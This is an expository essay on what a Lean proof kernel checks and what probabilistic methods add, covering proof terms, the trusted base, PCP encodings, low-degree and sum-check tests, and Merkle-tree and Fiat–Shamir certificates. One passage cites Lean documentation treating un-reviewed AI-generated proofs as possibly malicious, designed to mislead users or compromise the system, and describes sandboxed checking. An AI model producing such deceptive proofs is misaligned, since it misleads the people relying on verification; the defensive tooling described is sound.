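# What probabilistic spot-checking adds when a proof kernel can check a formal proof in full

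## What a proof kernel checks and what it takes as given

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step. Mathematicians and programmers write such proofs with proof assistants, of which Lean is now among the most widely used. Each of these proof assistants contains a proof kernel, a small program that reads the whole of a fully spelled-out proof and accepts or rejects it. In the early 1990s, theoretical computer scientists developed a different way of checking. A prover encodes a proof so that a verifier can read a few randomly chosen positions and still catch a false claim with high probability. Cryptographers have built on this idea to produce short messages showing that a long computation gave a stated result. Both methods can be applied to a kernel run, since it is a computation. What they could add to the kernel's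 full check depends on what the kernel does and what it never examines.

### A proof as an expression

Lean's language is a type theory, so every expression in it has a type. The number 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a function from numbers to numbers has a function type. Propositions are types too, and a proof of a proposition is an expression whose type is that proposition. Checking a proof is therefore the same job as type-checking a program, as zkSecurity's *An Introduction to Interactive Theorem Provers* points out.

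Take the inference from A and B to "A and B". The script below adapts an example from *Logic (Part II)*, a set of notes on Lean:

```
theorem both (A B : Prop) (hA : A) (hB : B) : A ∧ B := by
  constructor
  · exact hA
  · exact hB
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It claims that for any propositions A and B, given a proof `hA` of A and a proof `hB` of B, the proposition A ∧ B holds. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that build a proof piece by piece: `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, A and B, and each `exact` closes one of them with the proof at hand. None of these commands reaches the kernel. The kernel receives the claimed type, `∀ (A B : Prop), A → B → A ∧ B`, and an expression that is supposed to have that type:

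```
fun (A B : Prop) (hA : A) (hB : B) => @And.intro A B hA hB
```

This expression is the proof term. (The `@` means that every argument is explicit.) *Notes on Lean* reproduces Lean's definition of "and" as a structure with two fields, a proof of the left half and a proof of the right half, and `And.intro` as its constructor. The variable names in the line above are only for human readers. The kernel identifies a variable by counting outwards to the place that introduced it, so the body of the function is `And.intro` applied to variables 3, 2, 1 and 0, one argument at a time.

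To check the theorem, the kernel computes the proof term's type and compares it with the type the user claimed. It looks up `And.intro`, which, for any propositions a and b, turns a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of a ∧ b. It substitutes A for a and B for b, confirms that `hA` has type A and `hB` has type B, and computes the type of the whole function as `∀ (A B : Prop), A → B → A ∧ B`. This matches the claimed type, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the term were `@And.intro A B hB hA`, the kernel would reject it at the third argument, which should be a proof of A but is a proof of B. The term `@And.intro B A hB hA` would fail only at the final comparison, because it is a valid proof of B ∧ A.

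In that comparison, the kernel counts two differently written expressions as equal, or "definitionally equal", if unfolding their definitions and computing gives the same result. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, gives the example of a function `plusOne` that adds one to a number. The proof that `plusOne n` is the successor of n is the single word `rfl` (for reflexivity), and the kernel checks it by computing. A short proof can therefore require a long calculation. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024), which describes an independent checker for Lean, calls the worst-case complexity of the equality test "galactically large". The checker relies on heuristics to keep the test manageable for the proofs that people actually write. The test is also incomplete, meaning that it can fail on two expressions that are in fact equal. When the kernel rejects a proof,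 the statement may therefore still be true, and the proof may even be sound.

### Search, elaboration and checking

Proving a theorem in Lean involves finding a proof, elaborating it into a proof term, and checking that term in the kernel. Only the check has to be free of error for the proof to count. A mathematician, an automated tactic or an AI model making thousands of attempts first finds the proof. Elaboration then expands notation, fills in the arguments that the author left out, runs the tactics, and, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains, rewrites recursive definitions in terms of a few primitive operations. The kernel does not solve for missing pieces or analyse whether a recursive function terminates, because the elaborator has settled both in the term it produces. Finding and elaborating overlap in practice, since a tactic that searches for a proof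 does so during elaboration, but the kernel's check is clearly separate from both.

This arrangement is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. *Type Checking in Lean 4* uses the definition from a textbook by Adam Chlipala, in which a proof assistant satisfies the criterion when it produces proof terms in a small kernel language, even if it finds them with complicated procedures. Chlipala writes that to believe a proof, "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search" and rely on the kernel. A faulty tactic produces either no term or a wrong one, which the kernel rejects, so the fault may waste a user's time but does not put a false theorem into the library.

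Aesop is a Lean library that automates proof search. Its developers wanted to use a data type that Lean's logic forbids, so they marked the definition as unsafe, which lets the search program use it but keeps it out of any proof. Users can export and check the proofs that Aesop finds without checking Aesop itself.

The same tolerance extends to proofs written by a language model, but Lean source can run arbitrary code while Lean elaborates it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or compromise the system, and it puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious class. For such cases it recommends a tool named comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the proof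 term, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

That last comparison covers a gap in the de Bruijn criterion. The elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof, so if a file has changed what the symbol ∧ stands for, the kernel will correctly check a proof of the wrong proposition.

### Exporting a proof

Because the proof term is plain data, it can be exported from Lean. The official exporter, `lean4export`, writes out the files a user selects, and everything they depend on, in the kernel's language. Current versions use ndjson, a text format with one JSON record per line. An independent checker reads this file, rebuilds the list of definitions and theorems, checks each one, and prints the statements in readable form so that a person can confirm they are the intended ones.

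Users don't need to trust the exporter. If it garbles a proof, the checker will reject the proof, and if it garbles a statement, the garbled version will appear in the printout. Exporting also shrinks the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for acceptance to mean that the statement has a proof. Users who export no longer rely on the parts of Lean outside the kernel, such as the parser and the elaborator. They rely on the external checker, the machine that runs it, and the soundness of Lean's logic.

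The format is simple enough that several outsiders have written their own checkers. A talk from the developers of Lean lists the reference kernel in C++, two checkers in Rust (nanoda and nanobruijn) and Carneiro's Lean4Lean, which is written in Lean. Kernels do have faults, and a disagreement between two checkers exposes a fault that neither would reveal alone.

### The inputs that no kernel examines

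What a kernel establishes is conditional: this proof term proves this statement, given these definitions and these axioms.

The kernel checks that an axiom is a well-formed proposition and then accepts it without proof. If a user declares 0 = 1 as an axiom, the kernel accepts that too, and the user can then prove anything. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes two objects equal in a quotient if the relation that defines the quotient holds between them, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a given theorem, including those used by the theorems it depends on. If the proof is unfinished, the list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean inserts wherever an author has written the placeholder `sorry`.

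Such a list can also include an axiom named `Lean.trustCompiler`. It appears when an author settles a calculation by running compiled code and having the kernel accept the result, which can be far faster than evaluating the calculation step by step in the kernel. This adds the Lean compiler to the trusted base, and external checkers cannot check the proof because they have no access to that compiler. Authors who use this shortcut already give up some assurance for speed, and a succinct certificate (a short cryptographic message showing that a checker ran on a proof and accepted) offers a different version of the same tradeoff.

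The kernel checks more about a definition than about an axiom, but only its form. It verifies that the definition has the type it claims, and it applies strict rules to new data types because a careless one could make the logic inconsistent. It cannot check whether a definition matches its name. Suppose that a library defined `And` with a single field, a proof of the left half. The kernel would accept the definition, and A ∧ B would then follow from A alone. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that an adversary can alter a definition so deep in the library that no referee will look at it, or hide the change behind Unicode characters that resemble the usual ones. Such a file contains no logical error, but the reader misunderstands what the theorem is about.

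Finally, the kernel takes the formal statement as given. It checks the proof against that statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches the informal claim it is meant to express. A formal statement that doesn't match is called a misformalization, and the kernel accepts a valid proof of it just as it would for a correct statement.

### Checking a library once

Real proofs depend on other proofs. Even the proof of (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for real numbers in zkSecurity's introduction cites half a dozen library theorems by name. One of them, `mul_comm`, states that a times b equals b times a. Its proof depends on how the library constructs multiplication of real numbers, which in turn depends on the rational numbers, the integers and the natural numbers. If any theorem in this chain were false, the proof of the identity would no longer be sound. If the error also made it possible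 to prove a contradiction, every proposition in the language would become provable.

The kernel handles this depth by keeping a table, the environment, that maps names to declarations it has already admitted. The table starts empty, and the kernel adds each new declaration once it passes the check. A declaration may refer only to names already in the table. When `mul_comm` later appears inside another proof, the kernel looks up the name and uses the proposition that the theorem establishes, without checking its proof again. Carneiro's checker sorts the declarations of a compiled library so that each comes after the ones it uses, and checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in this way. According to the talk from Lean's developers, Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems.

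Without the table, the work could grow exponentially. If each lemma in a chain cites its predecessor twice, then writing out the proof of lemma n with every citation replaced by the proof behind it takes 2ⁿ copies of the proof of lemma 0. At n = 30 that is more than a billion copies, whereas with the table the kernel checks 31 short proofs.

In everyday use, Lean does not check the library at all. After Lean has built a file, it stores the checked results in a compiled form, and later files import them without checking them again. The tick marks beside a finished theorem mean that the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports, but not that the imports were checked honestly. A separate tool, `lean4checker`, replays stored proofs through the kernel. It can replay everything a theorem depends on, or only chosen files, in which case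 it assumes the rest are correct.

A full check, in the strict sense, is a kernel run that examines every step of a proof and of everything the proof depends on. Someone who has already run a full check on the library the proof uses, or who trusts whoever did, only has to check the new proof. Anyone else has to check the proof and all its dependencies, even if the theorem is small.

### What is left to save

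A full check covers every step of the proof, so a probabilistic check of the same proof under the same rules cannot find an error that the full check would miss. At best, it makes the verifier almost certain that the full check would succeed. Both checks take the same axioms, definitions and statement as given.

Spot-checking can only reduce the time, memory or disclosure that a full kernel check requires. The verifier must hold the proof and the library it depends on in memory, and nobody can run a kernel on a proof that its owner keeps secret. Where a verifier has the time and memory and the owner is willing to show the proof, the full check is the better choice and random sampling adds nothing. The case for sampling, or for a certificate, depends on finding verifiers of machine-generated proofs who lack time, memory or access to the proof, and for whom this is a more pressing problem than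 the meaning of what the check confirms.

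## Spot-checking a proof: random sampling and probabilistically checkable encodings

The simplest way to save time over a full check is to check a random sample of the proof's steps and accept the proof if they are all correct. This works poorly on an ordinary formal proof but well once the prover has rewritten the proof in a redundant form. Most of the theory of probabilistic checking concerns that rewriting.

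### Why sampling an ordinary proof fails

Suppose a proof has a billion steps and exactly one is false. A verifier who checks a million different steps, chosen at random, has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one and otherwise accepts the bad proof.

In general, let the proof have N steps, of which b are false, and let the verifier check m different steps. The sample misses every false step with probability

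C(N − b, m) / C(N, m),

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of N. For b = 1 this equals 1 − m/N. The formula is easier to read if the verifier draws each step afresh and may draw the same one twice. Write δ = b/N for the fraction of false steps. Each draw misses with probability 1 − δ, so m draws all miss with probability (1 − δ)^m, which is at most e^(−δm). To push this below a target ε, it is enough to take m = ln(1/ε)/δ. The length of the proof has dropped out, and only the fraction of false steps matters.

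| False steps in a billion | Fraction | Random draws needed to miss with probability below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001% | about 13.8 billion |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 13,809 |
| 100 million | 10% | 132 |
| 500 million | 50% | 20 |

If a proof has only one false step, checking it by random sampling takes more work than reading the whole proof. A dishonest prover needs only one, because every later step can be valid once a false step yields 0 = 1. Copying each line many times would not help because, as Arora points out in *How NP Got a New Definition*, the prover could submit a document in which the false line appears only once. The verifier needs a format in which a false claim always produces errors in a constant fraction of positions, whoever writes the proof.

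### Spreading an error with polynomials

Error-correcting codes have roughly this property. They turn messages into longer strings, called codewords, and the codewords of two different messages differ in many places. The codes behind probabilistic proof checking use polynomials over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The numbers 0 to 100, with arithmetic modulo 101, form such a field.

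For example, a computation that starts at 1 and doubles three times has the record 1, 2, 4, 8. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 takes these values at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover writes down its value at all 101 points of the field. Changing the third entry to 5 gives a different polynomial, which agrees with the first at 0, 1 and 3. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3, so it has no other roots, and changing one of the record's four entries therefore changes 98 of the 101 values the prover writes down.

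The same holds for polynomials in several variables, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Let f be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d over a finite field F. If each variable is given a value chosen independently and uniformly at random from F, then f is zero with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in F. The one-variable case follows from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, and the general case follows by induction on the number of variables.

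Suppose someone claims that (x + y)² = x² + xy + y². Testing the claim at x = 3 and y = 5 shows that it is false, because the left side is 64 and the right side is 49. The two sides differ by xy, a polynomial of degree 2, so over the field with 101 elements, a test at a random point misses the mistake with probability at most 2/101, or 1.98%. The exact probability is 1.97%, because xy is zero for 201 of the 10,201 pairs, those where x or y is zero. In a field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, the chance of missing the mistake is below one in 10¹⁸. Verified zkEVM's *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean*, a blueprint for machine-checked proofs about cryptographic protocols, uses this comparison of two polynomials at a random point as a building block, with the same error bound of d/|F|, where d is the degree and |F| is the number of elements in the field.

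However, encoding alone doesn't expose a false record. The record 1, 2, 5, 8 has a valid codeword, and the verifier has no correct codeword to compare it with. The record is false because it breaks the doubling rule, so the rule must also be expressed as a statement about polynomials.

### Turning a computation into polynomials

*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) showed how to do this for any computation, including a run of a proof checker. The method starts with the machine's history, a list of what it did at each moment. An error in the history is either a wrong processor step or a memory read that returns something other than what the machine last stored there. Comparing neighbouring entries reveals a wrong step, but a wrong read can involve entries that are far apart. So each entry also records when the machine last used the same memory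 cell, and a second copy of the history, sorted by those times, puts the conflicting entries next to each other. A sorting network with fixed wiring produces this copy.

The result is a large graph with a symbol, or "colour", at each node and a short list of colour pairs that may appear on neighbouring nodes. The history is correct exactly when every neighbouring pair of colours is on the list. The graph is only slightly larger than the original computation's running time, by a factor of a power of the logarithm.

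Next, each node gets an address. In the doubling example, the addresses were 0 to 3. For a billion nodes, a polynomial in one variable would have a degree of almost a billion, and the verifier would need a billion values to determine it. Using several variables keeps the degree low. A billion is 1,000³, so three numbers from 0 to 999 can serve as an address. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 in each variable equals the recorded colour at every address, and its total degree is at most 2,997.

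Then the rules become polynomials. For the doubling computation with record polynomial P, define

R(x) = P(x + 1) − 2P(x).

The record is correct if P(0) = 1 and R is zero at 0, 1 and 2. For the false record 1, 2, 5, 8, R takes the values 0, 1 and −2. In the graph, one polynomial is zero exactly when a node has a legal colour, and others are zero exactly when a pair of neighbours avoids a forbidden combination. Logical formulas describe the graph's wiring, and we can turn them into arithmetic by replacing "p and q" with the product pq and "not p" with 1 − p. "Or" can be written using "and" and "not". The entire check is now whether certain low-degree polynomials are zero at every address.

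One more step combines these claims into one. A list of ordinary fractions is all zeros exactly when the sum of their squares is zero. The correct doubling record gives 0 + 0 + 0, and the false one gives 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. In a finite field, nonzero squares can sum to zero, so in that case Babai and colleagues multiply the values by powers of a random number before adding them, which makes accidental cancellation unlikely.

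### The low-degree test

The prover now supplies a table of the record polynomial's values on a grid much larger than the set of addresses, along with tables of partial sums. The verifier trusts none of these tables. The first might not contain the values of a low-degree polynomial, in which case the Schwartz–Zippel lemma would not apply to it.

To test this, the verifier picks a random line through the grid. Along any line, a polynomial of total degree d becomes a one-variable polynomial of degree at most d, so d + 1 points determine it. The verifier reads d + 1 points on the line, computes the polynomial through them, and compares it with the table at one more random point on the line. For the record with a billion addresses, this takes about 3,000 readings. Arora describes a version with fewer lookups, in which the prover also supplies a table listing the polynomial for every line. The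 verifier looks up the polynomial for one line and compares it with the main table at one point.

Let δ be the fraction of the table's entries that would have to change to make it a polynomial of degree d. The test that uses fewer resources rejects with probability at least δ/2 or 0.1, whichever is smaller. A table that differs from every such polynomial in at least 20% of its entries therefore fails at least one time in ten. The probability that it passes 132 independent repetitions is below one in a million (see the table above).

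A table that matches a polynomial except for a few altered values will usually pass, and a later test might read one of those values. The verifier therefore never relies on a single reading. To find the value at a point, it reads the table at many other points along a random line or curve through that point, then uses standard error correction to recover the polynomial's value there. Babai and colleagues show that this works even if 15% of the table is wrong.

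### The consistency test

The verifier must still check the prover's claimed sum over all addresses without adding up a billion terms. It does this one variable at a time, as a small example shows.

Let f(x, y) = x + 2xy, and suppose the prover claims that the values of f at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1 add up to 5. The true values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The verifier looks up a polynomial in the table that is supposed to equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The true polynomial is 4x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would show that the claim is false. To be consistent with the claim, the table has to contain a false polynomial, such as 3x + 1, whose values 1 and 4 add up to 5.

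The verifier picks a random x from the field with 101 elements, say 7. The false polynomial gives 22 and the true one gives 28. They agree only at x = 1, so the prover had one chance in 101 of escaping detection at this step. The false claim is now f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 22, which involves only y. The true polynomial in y is 7 + 14y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 28, so the table must contain another false polynomial to match 22, for instance 4 + 14y. The verifier picks y = 10. Modulo 101, the table's polynomial gives 43, but f(7, 10) is 46, so the verifier rejects.

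If f has m variables and degree at most d in each, a false total passes all m rounds with probability at most dm/|F|, which is 2/101 here. The verifier evaluates f itself at only one point. In the construction for computations, it computes that value from a few readings of the record polynomial.

### Repeating the tests

Suppose one complete round of these tests accepts a false claim with probability at most one half. A verifier who runs k rounds with fresh random choices then accepts the claim with probability at most 2^(−k), which is less than one in a million for k = 20. The prover does no extra work, because every round reads the same encoded proof.

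The calculation assumes that the prover fixed the proof before the verifier chose the questions. Babai and colleagues considered a prover who saves space by running a program that computes each requested entry on demand, and noted that such a program could adapt its answers to earlier questions. Their remedy was to put one of the questions, chosen at random, to a separate copy of the program and reject if the answers differ. (Later systems bind the prover with cryptographic commitments.)

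### The 1991 result

With these tools, Babai and colleagues proved that a computer can transform any formal proof into a "transparent" proof of the same theorem. Let N be the combined length of the statement and the proof. For any ε > 0, the transformation takes time N^(1+ε), and the verifier's check takes time (log N)^(O(1/ε)). The verifier always accepts a correctly written transparent proof. If it accepts a submitted proof for more than 1% of its possible random choices, the statement it received is within 1% of the encoding of a theorem that has a proof. Any errors in the submitted proof are then few enough that a simple random procedure can correct each digit.

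The verifier's time is a power of the logarithm of N, and the power depends on ε. The logarithm grows slowly (for the number of particles in the visible universe, it is under 300), but a high power of it can still be large. For N equal to a billion, the base-2 logarithm is about 30. If every hidden constant were 1, choosing ε = 0.5 would give an encoded proof of about 3 × 10¹³ symbols and a check of 900 steps. Choosing ε = 0.1 would shrink the encoded proof to about 8 billion symbols but raise the check to 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps, far more than it takes to read the original. The theorem guarantees a saving for long enough proofs without giving the required length.

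In the setup that Babai and colleagues described in 1991, "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers" even if the supercomputers run faulty software on untested hardware. The same small checker works for all problems, so engineers could build it into a chip and test it thoroughly once. Users of a proof kernel don't have to trust whatever found the proof, and with this checker they wouldn't have to trust the machine that ran the kernel either.

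Three decades later, Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives the modern version, in which a cell phone monitors a powerful but untrusted supercomputer. He adds that with naive implementations of the early theory, the prover would have needed trillions of years even for very short computations, and that the computation required has fallen greatly since the early 2010s.

### The PCP theorem

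The 1991 verifier reads a number of positions that grows slowly with the length of the proof. In 1992, Arora, Lund and colleagues built on work by Arora and Safra to reduce that number to a constant, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*. This result, the PCP theorem, covers every claim in NP, meaning every claim with a certificate that an ordinary program can check in polynomial time. For any such claim of length n, there is a verifier that tosses on the order of log n coins and reads a number of bits of the proof that does not depend on n. If the claim is true, some proof makes the verifier accept with certainty. If it is false, the verifier rejects every supposed proof with probability at least one half.

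The PCP theorem applies to formal mathematics because "this statement has a proof of at most n symbols in set theory" is a claim in NP. For Lean, n has to measure the kernel's running time, since a short Lean proof can require a long calculation. According to Arora, a checker needs to read only about 300 bits of the encoded proof for an error probability of 2^(−100), however long the proof is.

Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* describes an equivalent form of the theorem that relates it to sampling. A computer can rewrite any claim in NP as a long list of constraints, each involving only a few bits. If the claim is true, some choice of bits satisfies all the constraints; if it is false, every choice violates at least a fixed fraction of them. With older ways of rewriting a computation as constraints, nearly all the constraints of a false claim can be satisfied at once, as in the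 case of one bad step in a billion.

Arora and colleagues reduce the number of bits read from slowly growing to constant by combining two verifiers. Once the outer verifier has chosen its positions, it only has to decide whether the few bits there satisfy a small circuit. Instead of reading all those bits, it can use an inner verifier, which reads only a little of a probabilistically checkable proof that they satisfy the circuit. If the outer verifier reads q₁(n) bits and the inner one reads q₂(n), the combination reads about q₂(q₁(n)). The method needs encodings that let the inner verifier confirm it is testing the same bits, and most of the technical work went into those encodings.

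The PCP theorem limits how many bits of the proof the verifier reads and how many coins it tosses, but the definition allows the verifier any running time polynomial in the length of the claim. In the example from set theory, that length includes n, the permitted length of the proof. The verifier in the 1991 theorem reads more of the proof, but the theorem limits its running time more tightly, which matters more to someone who wants to avoid running a kernel.

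### What remains for the verifier and the prover

Under both theorems, the verifier must still account for the whole statement. The query count in the PCP theorem covers only bits read from the proof, and Arora and colleagues state that the verifier may read the entire input, which here is the statement. The 1991 verifier doesn't run long enough to read a long statement, so it requires one already written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise a prover could change one symbol of the statement, such as by replacing "less than" with "at most", and supply a correct proof of the altered version. A verifier that samples a few places would probably miss the change. In encoded form, the altered statement differs from the original in a large fraction of positions.

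Someone has to produce that encoding, which takes nearly linear time. A verifier who wants to know which statement was encoded must either do the encoding or trust whoever did it. Babai and colleagues expected statements to be long because a self-contained theorem, in their account, includes the definitions of its field, the axioms, the rules of inference and even the rules for parsing the notation. Reading and understanding all this takes further work beyond the encoding.

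The prover needs a complete formal proof to start with. It must then run the check, record the run, and compute tables that are longer than the record. In the example with a billion addresses, a grid with 30,000 values for each coordinate keeps the error in the Schwartz–Zippel lemma near 10%. That grid has 2.7 × 10¹³ points, or 27,000 for each step of the original record, and the prover must also compute the tables of partial sums.

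### Cheaper steps instead of fewer steps

Random evaluation of polynomials can also speed up checking without an encoded proof. *Proof verification by polynomial fingerprinting* (Prunescu 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) replaces each formula in a proof with a small matrix of numbers and carries out the proof on the matrices.

Prunescu gives each symbol a random element of a large finite field, plus one more for each of its argument places. An element x becomes the matrix A(x) with rows (x, 1) and (0, 1). If the implication arrow has the elements i, i₁ and i₂, the matrix of φ → ψ is

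[φ → ψ] = A(i) + A(i₁)[φ] + A(i₂)[ψ].

The order of multiplication matters for matrices, so a product of matrices records a path through the formula's tree. Before random numbers replace the variables, the matrix entries are polynomials, and different formulas have different matrices.

Modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, becomes a calculation that solves the equation above for [ψ]. For example, let proposition A have the element 2 and B the element 4, with i = 3, i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 7. The matrix of A → B then has rows (41, 15) and (0, 3). Subtracting A(3) and A(5)[A] leaves the rows (28, 8) and (0, 1), and multiplying on the left by the inverse of A(7) gives (4, 1) and (0, 1), the matrix of B. Three numbers encode a formula of any length, since the lower left entry of its matrix is always zero. Substituting an expression for a variable also takes one step, no matter how often the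 variable occurs, whereas the earlier methods Prunescu describes need a proof line for each occurrence.

The verifier works through the proof from the axioms, computing each line's matrix from the matrices of the lines it uses. It then computes the matrix of the claimed conclusion directly and compares it with the one derived through the proof. Let p be the size of the field and d the degree of the polynomials under comparison. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if the two matrices differ as polynomials, they agree at the random point with probability at most d/p. Prunescu writes that a proof whose matrices match is correct "with probability ≤ n/p", where n is the number of variables. Read literally, this would make a matching proof almost certainly wrong. The lemma's bound also depends on the degree, not on the number of variables. The degree grows with the depth of the formulas, and modus ponens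 adds to it because it divides by i₂ and those denominators have to be cleared. Even so, with d = 1,000 and p near 2⁶¹, the bound is about 4 × 10^(−16).

This method does a matrix calculation for every line of the proof, so the verifier's time still grows in proportion to the number of lines. Each line takes less time to check when formulas are long, and the prover doesn't have to write an encoded proof. Prunescu works out one example, the five-line proof of A → A, and reports no timings. The paper covers propositional and first-order logic and sketches extensions to several other logics, but it doesn't cover a type theory with definitional equality, like Lean's.

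### Proofs too long to write

The theory also extends to proofs too long to write down. Arora and Barak give an example about graphs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. To prove that G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, a prover could write a table with one bit for every possible graph on the same number of nodes, using 0 for a relabelled G₀ and 1 for a relabelled G₁. The verifier picks G₀ or G₁ at random, shuffles its labels, looks up the shuffled graph in the table, and accepts if the bit matches the graph it picked. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so every table fails half the time. The verifier reads only one bit, but for graphs with 26 nodes the table has 2³²⁵ bits, more than the number of particles in the visible universe.

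Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved the general result that the 1991 paper drew on. A verifier that runs in polynomial time can check any claim whose ordinary proof is exponentially long, if it can look up any position in a suitable encoding of the proof. Each look-up takes little time because the address of a position in a string of length 2ⁿ has only n bits. In a later version of the theorem, analogous to the PCP theorem, the verifier needs only a constant number of look-ups.

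Only the verifier is realistic in these results. Babai, Fortnow and Lund assume "all-powerful" provers, although they show that for problems solvable in exponential time, honest provers need no more than exponential power. Even that is out of reach for inputs of moderate size. Having a program compute each answer on request does not remove the difficulty, because a single value of the record polynomial at a random point generally depends on every entry of the record. Computing one answer can therefore take as long as going through the whole exponentially long proof.

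Work on delegating real computations therefore limits the prover's running time too. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) requires an honest prover to run in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, so that a server can run a computation for a client and prove the result correct. Certifying a kernel run is such a task. The prover has the resources to run the kernel, and the open question is how much computation the encoding adds.

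## How a checker run becomes a short certificate

A prover that has encoded a kernel run still has to give the verifier access to the encoding. In the earlier example with a billion addresses, the record of the run takes about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and the encoded table takes 54 terabytes. The verifier needs only a few thousand entries, but if the prover sends the table, the verifier has to receive all of it to get them. Micali (2000) points out in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that this takes more work than receiving the original proof.

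The prover also can't keep the table and just answer questions about it. When a claim is false, every table fails many of the verifier's tests, but any one set of questions has answers that would pass. A dishonest prover can wait for the questions and then invent those answers, and according to Micali this can succeed every time. The prover therefore has to commit to the whole table, without sending it, before learning the questions.

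### Committing to the encoded proof

Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, solved this problem with a hash tree, or Merkle tree. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short one, for example 256 bits. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same hash.

Suppose the table has eight entries, v₀ to v₇. The prover hashes them in pairs, so that h₀₁ = H(v₀, v₁), h₂₃ = H(v₂, v₃) and so on. It then hashes those four results in pairs, and hashes the two resulting values together to get the root of the tree. The prover sends only the root, which commits it to all eight entries.

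If the verifier later asks for v₃, the prover sends v₃ along with v₂, h₀₁ and h₄₅₆₇, the hash that covers the right half of the table. The verifier computes H(v₂, v₃), hashes h₀₁ with the result, hashes that with h₄₅₆₇, and compares the outcome with the root. To pass off a different v₃, the prover would have to get the same root from different inputs, which requires a hash collision somewhere along the path.

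The protocol takes four messages. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a family and sends it, and the prover replies with the root. The verifier then sends the positions to read, and the prover returns those entries with their paths. For the table with 2.7 × 10¹³ entries, the tree has 45 levels, so each entry comes with about 1.4 kilobytes of hashes. The 3,000 readings of one low-degree test take a little over 4 megabytes instead of 54 terabytes.

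Kilian analysed the security of this protocol only informally. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) proves that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most the sum of the underlying PCP's error probability, the probability that an attacker breaks the commitment, and a small tolerance. The proof reruns a cheating prover many times, until the fragments it opens add up to almost a whole table, so the attacker in the second term runs for much longer than the cheating prover, which weakens the guarantee considerably. For an ideal 256-bit hash, a table with 2⁴⁵ entries and a cheating prover that runs for 2⁸⁰ steps, the bound on the added error is one in four if the hidden constants are 1. The bound falls to 2⁻⁹⁶ if the analysis treats the hash as a random function and has access to every query the prover makes to it. The one-in-four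 bound doesn't imply that an attack exists, and Chiesa and colleagues get a much better bound by assuming that the hash also resists attackers whose running time is limited only on average.

### Computing the questions with a hash function

Kilian's protocol convinces only the verifier who asks the questions, because someone who reads the messages afterwards cannot tell whether the prover knew the questions in advance. Micali removed the interaction, so the prover can publish one certificate for everybody. The prover hashes the claim together with the root of the tree and uses the output, in place of the verifier's random choices, to select which positions to open. The certificate consists of the root, the opened entries and their paths, and anyone can recompute the hash and repeat the checks.

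The prover needs the root to compute the questions, and changing any entry of the table changes the root and therefore the questions. Micali compares this to a step in a digital signature scheme by Fiat and Shamir. Replacing a verifier's random message with a hash of what the prover has sent so far is now called the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

A prover in a live exchange has one attempt, and a failure exposes it. A prover working alone can retry in private, so it needs a harder test. With 20 rounds of testing, a false claim passes for about one root in a million. After each failure, the prover can change an unimportant entry, recompute the 45 hashes above it, and check whether the claim passes the new questions. A computer could make a million such attempts in seconds. With 128 rounds, the prover would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts on average, which would take 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts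 per second.

Micali proved the method sound for an idealized hash, a random function that everyone can query. If its outputs have k bits, a cheating prover that makes up to 2^(k/8) queries succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k/16), provided k is large enough for the claim in question. Real systems use an ordinary hash function, and no general theorem justifies the replacement. Micali cites a result by Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, who constructed special algorithms for which the replacement fails, though he adds that this need not affect his construction.

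### Proofs and arguments

With the hash tree, the verifier's assurance depends on the prover having limited computing power. Katz's *ZK Proofs* defines a proof system as one in which a false claim fails with high probability whatever the prover does. In an argument system, this holds only for provers with limited computing power (formally, polynomial time). The PCP theorem is about proofs, since no table makes a false claim pass reliably, however long the prover spent constructing it. Kilian's and Micali's constructions are arguments, because a prover with unlimited time could find hash collisions.

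In Micali's version, certificates of false claims exist. A tiny fraction of the tables that a prover could commit to have roots that hash to questions whose answers in the table happen to pass the check. The verifier relies on nobody having had time to find such a table. Micali imagines finding a valid certificate in a pattern of sand on a beach. Wind and waves may have produced it, but they too have had only limited time, so it would still be convincing if the system's parameters were large enough.

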